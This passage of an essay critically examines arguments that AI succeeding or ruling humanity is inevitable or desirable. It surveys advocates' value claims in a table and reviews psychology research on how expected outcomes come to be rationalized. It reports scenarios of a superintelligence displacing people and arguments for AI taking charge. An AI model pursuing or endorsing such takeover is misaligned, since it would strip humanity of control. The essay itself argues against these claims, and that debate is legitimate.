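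No one can have a duty to prevent an inevitable outcome, but that doesn't mean the outcome should be welcomed. Nobody could have prevented the earthquake that destroyed Lisbon in 1755, and it was still a catastrophe. Some people argued that it must have been for the best, and Voltaire wrote *Candide* partly to mock them.

The Serenity Prayer ends with a request for the wisdom to tell what can be changed from what can't. Resisting something that can't be stopped wastes effort, but giving up on something that could have been stopped may mean losing everything that resistance would have saved. Giving up is usually the worse mistake when the stakes are this high, so people should be very sure that succession is inevitable before treating it that way.

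### What is left without inevitability

A case for welcoming succession needs a claim about value, and some writers offer one. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people could create artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, they should arrange for humanity to die out so that those creatures could have the planet's resources. Many readers will find this monstrous, but it does address whether replacement would be good. It doesn't depend on inevitability, because it concerns what people should do if they have a choice.

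Teslo describes a gentler example from the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo objected that it is unclear how anyone could satisfy themselves of that, and asked when most of humanity would get to consent. These are good objections, and they don't depend on how likely such an AI is.

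The most elaborate attempt is *The Silicon Man*, the Arena essay about Musk's bootloader. Its author, Ginevra Lily Davis, assumes that aliens visit in 10,000 years and find no people, only a superintelligent AI busy with its own projects. She asks whether human life would have had a meaning. It would have had a purpose, because building the AI was the most consequential thing that people ever did. But she recognises that a purpose isn't enough, and cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. If people discovered that aliens had bred them for food, they would know why they existed, but they wouldn't regard it as the meaning of life.

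Davis therefore wants a meaning that is cosmic in scale, connected to ordinary lives, and good. On the second requirement, she points out that today's models learn from trillions of words and word fragments that people wrote, in everything from great novels to Reddit threads. The third is harder to meet. She bets that there is some meaning to be found in the universe, and that minds much greater than ours will find it.

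Being eaten might also be inevitable, as in Nozick's example, so she needed to give a reason to welcome succession as well as predict it. Her bet is such a reason, if it is a good bet. But she also writes that a superintelligence would have no reason to do what its makers wanted, and might clear people away as builders clear away ants. She doesn't explain why it would look for meaning rather than something else, such as more silicon.

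The other advocates would still have some reasons to welcome succession even if every claim that AI cannot be stopped were false.

| Advocate | What remains | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | AIs are our offspring, and more intelligence makes a better world | Whether AIs would have much of what parents hope for in a child |
| Schmidhuber | It is a privilege to take part in something like the origin of life | Whether pride in it outweighs what people would lose |
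| Musk | Abundance for everyone, and the survival of consciousness | Whether people live to enjoy it, and whether AIs are conscious |
| Altman | Merging with AI avoids a war between two species | Whether anyone builds the rival species |
| Levandowski | The AI may reward those who helped it | Whether it comes to rule, and is grateful |
| Verdon | Growth, variety and freedom from central control | Whether people share in the growth |
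| Mechanize | Wealth, longer lives and less pain | Who controls the machines |

Levandowski's argument is weakened most, because nobody needs to win the favour of a ruler who may never take power. Altman's argument also loses most of its force, though perhaps he would still wish to merge. According to Torres, Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon, which suggests that he wants to become software for its own sake. A person may have excellent reasons to want that, but they aren't reasons for other people to do the same or to be ruled by those who have. Other people keep a choice only in the version of the merge that Torres calls the "coexistence view", the hope that enhanced and ordinary humans could live side by side.

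Musk and the founders of Mechanize have the strongest remaining case, since nearly everybody values health and abundance. But these are reasons to want very capable AI, not to want it in charge. A cure for cancer is just as good if people can still switch off the AI that found it. To justify succession, an advocate has to argue that people can't have abundance without it, or that AIs would distribute resources better than people do.

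Even a person who accepts one of these value claims may prefer to wait. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* ends with a list of replies to succession, including that people are still far from as wise as they could become, individually or together. A wiser humanity could still decide to hand over to AI later, but if people handed over now and regretted it, they probably couldn't reverse the decision.

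### How expected certainty changes people's judgement

Hume said that writers slip from "is" to "ought" without noticing. Psychologists have found that people do something similar with "likely" and "good".

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, started from the finding that people tend to give higher desirability ratings to statements they consider more probable. In a 1960 study, the average correlation between the two ratings was 0.40 over 48 statements, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. This could be wishful thinking, in which people expect what they want. To find out whether people also come to want what they expect, a psychologist has to change the expectation and see whether the desire changes too.

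In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. The survey began with a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. There were five versions of the forecast, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Each person then rated how desirable a Gore presidency and a Bush presidency would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

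Republicans liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win, and liked Bush less when he seemed likely to lose. Democrats also liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose. They liked Bush slightly more when he seemed likely to win, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Independent and undecided voters, who presumably cared less, showed no trend for either candidate.

In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Some read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either small or very large. The more likely a very large rise was, the less the students minded it, and the less likely a very large cut was, the less they wanted it. The odds made no difference to how they felt about small changes. People seem to adjust their feelings mainly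 about things that matter to them, as AI succession would.

People don't adjust their ratings very far, though. The students preferred a cut to a rise whatever the odds, and in the election survey, party affiliation affected ratings far more than the forecast did.

Ten years later, Laurin and colleagues compared how people react to likely and certain outcomes. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group heard nothing more, while another read that the government had decided to bring in the new limits and that this would definitely happen. The rest read that the limits would come in if most officials voted for them, which they probably would. Compared with students who had heard of no decision, those who thought the limits were certain liked them more, and those who thought the vote might still fail liked them less, though the second difference just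 missed statistical significance. Both reactions came mostly from students who drove a lot.

They repeated the test with 258 Americans and a ban on using a mobile phone at the wheel. People who read that the United States would definitely introduce the ban said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who read that officials might still vote it down said it mattered more. A "quite small" chance of defeat had about the same effect as a "reasonable" one. Reading about the same ban in India made no clear difference.

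If people react to AI in the same way, listeners who are told that succession is very likely might want to defend what they stand to lose, while those who are told it is inevitable might start to see advantages in losing it. Laurin and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, suggesting that citizens put up with a government that seems permanent and turn against it once they see a similar one fall. By that reasoning, a single successful agreement to limit AI could stir up more opposition than repeated warnings would.

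There are several reasons to treat this evidence with caution. The two papers don't fully agree, since Kay's students already viewed a fee rise more favourably at 80 per cent likelihood, well short of certainty. Only about 25 students saw each version of the speed limit story and about 17 saw each version of the tuition story, and groups that small can reliably detect only large differences. A lower speed limit in town is also a much smaller change than the end of human control. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise everything, and gave the example of a government suddenly announcing that it would arrange all marriages. AI succession might well be another such case.

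The third piece of evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin compared people's views just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably on the Tuesday after it began than on the Tuesday before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Smokers in Ontario reported what share of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, then answered again shortly before or after the province banned smoking there. Those asked again after the ban remembered having smoked less in those places than they had originally said, while those asked again before it gave much the same answers as the first time.

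The largest of the studies followed 621 Americans through the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. They viewed it more favourably in the days after the inauguration than in the weeks before. Even people who had wanted someone else to win and thought Trump did badly at the inauguration showed this change, so pleasant surprise alone can't explain it. The change also didn't depend on whether they said they had recently learned something new about Trump, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* Laurin described the change as rationalization rather than a rational response. She had registered the study's design and analysis in advance, which makes it the best evidence of the three.

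If AI takes over gradually, people may come to like each stage soon after it arrives, so their approval would be weak evidence that the stage was a good idea. An advocate of AI could also fairly point out that people's opposition beforehand may overstate how unhappy they will be.

Some of the theory behind this research is in doubt. It draws on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with each other or with their behaviour, and adjust something to relieve the discomfort. In a classic experiment, people argue for a view they don't hold and then move towards it. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest attempt yet to repeat that experiment in many laboratories, which failed. Kay and Laurin used different experiments, so their results may stand, but the failure is a reason to be less confident in explanations that rely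 on dissonance.

None of these experiments was about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI on 2,142 Americans. Those who read that AI would be good for the environment became more optimistic about it and less keen on regulation. This suggests a short message can shift people's views of AI policy. But the messages differed in whether AI sounded good or bad, not in whether it sounded avoidable. A direct test would describe the same AI future to everyone, call it inevitable to some and likely to others, and ask how good it would be and whether governments should try to prevent it.

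### Why the idea of succession spreads

Kulveit's essay applies this sort of psychology to the advocates. He thinks people who build AI are under several strains. They want to be good but know the arguments that their work is dangerous. They are sad that machines may make their own talents pointless, and they dread extinction. They don't want to end up on the losing side of history, and they grew up believing that technology makes life better. A belief that relieves all these strains has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it is true. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful and unstoppable heir relieves them very well, because it makes the builder a hero, puts him on the winning side and promises a good future.

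He lists the ideas that people combine to form such beliefs. Some are complaints about human cruelty, which make the loss of humanity seem less serious. Others present AIs as our children, or as victims of a prejudice like racism. Stories that present the outcome as inevitable make defeat feel destined, and he quotes Mechanize's line about the "only real choice" as an example. He adds that chatbots now pass on milder versions of these ideas, usually as talk of partnership between humans and AI.

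This persuasively explains why a tired engineer might find the idea attractive. The employee who told Teslo that superintelligence couldn't be stopped seems to fit only half of the explanation. He had accepted the outcome but hadn't persuaded himself that it was good or that he was a hero.

Kulveit is less convincing when he warns readers to distrust anyone who claims to understand the arc of history, on the grounds that every genocidal ideology has made the same claim. Martin Luther King made a similar claim when he said that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends towards justice, and such a claim can be true even if genocidal ideologies have also made it.

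Several readers made a more basic objection, that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. A child may believe that the Earth is round only because she wants to please the teacher who told her so, but the belief is still true. One reader noted that the economist Tyler Cowen has explained the opposite belief in a similar way, suggesting that people worry about extinction from AI partly because they enjoy having a momentous secret. If such explanations could refute a belief, they would refute both beliefs.

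Kulveit answered that he doesn't think the belief spreads because it is convincing. He wrote that questions about value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and tend to find them for what they already wanted to believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of succession he describes. Shiller is one exception, as his paper defends something very similar.

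His explanation does give listeners a legitimate reason to discount AI developers' confidence that replacement is inevitable. If developers would find inevitability comforting whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them believe in it is poor evidence that it is true. Listeners should instead judge the reasons developers offer, just as they would with someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone.
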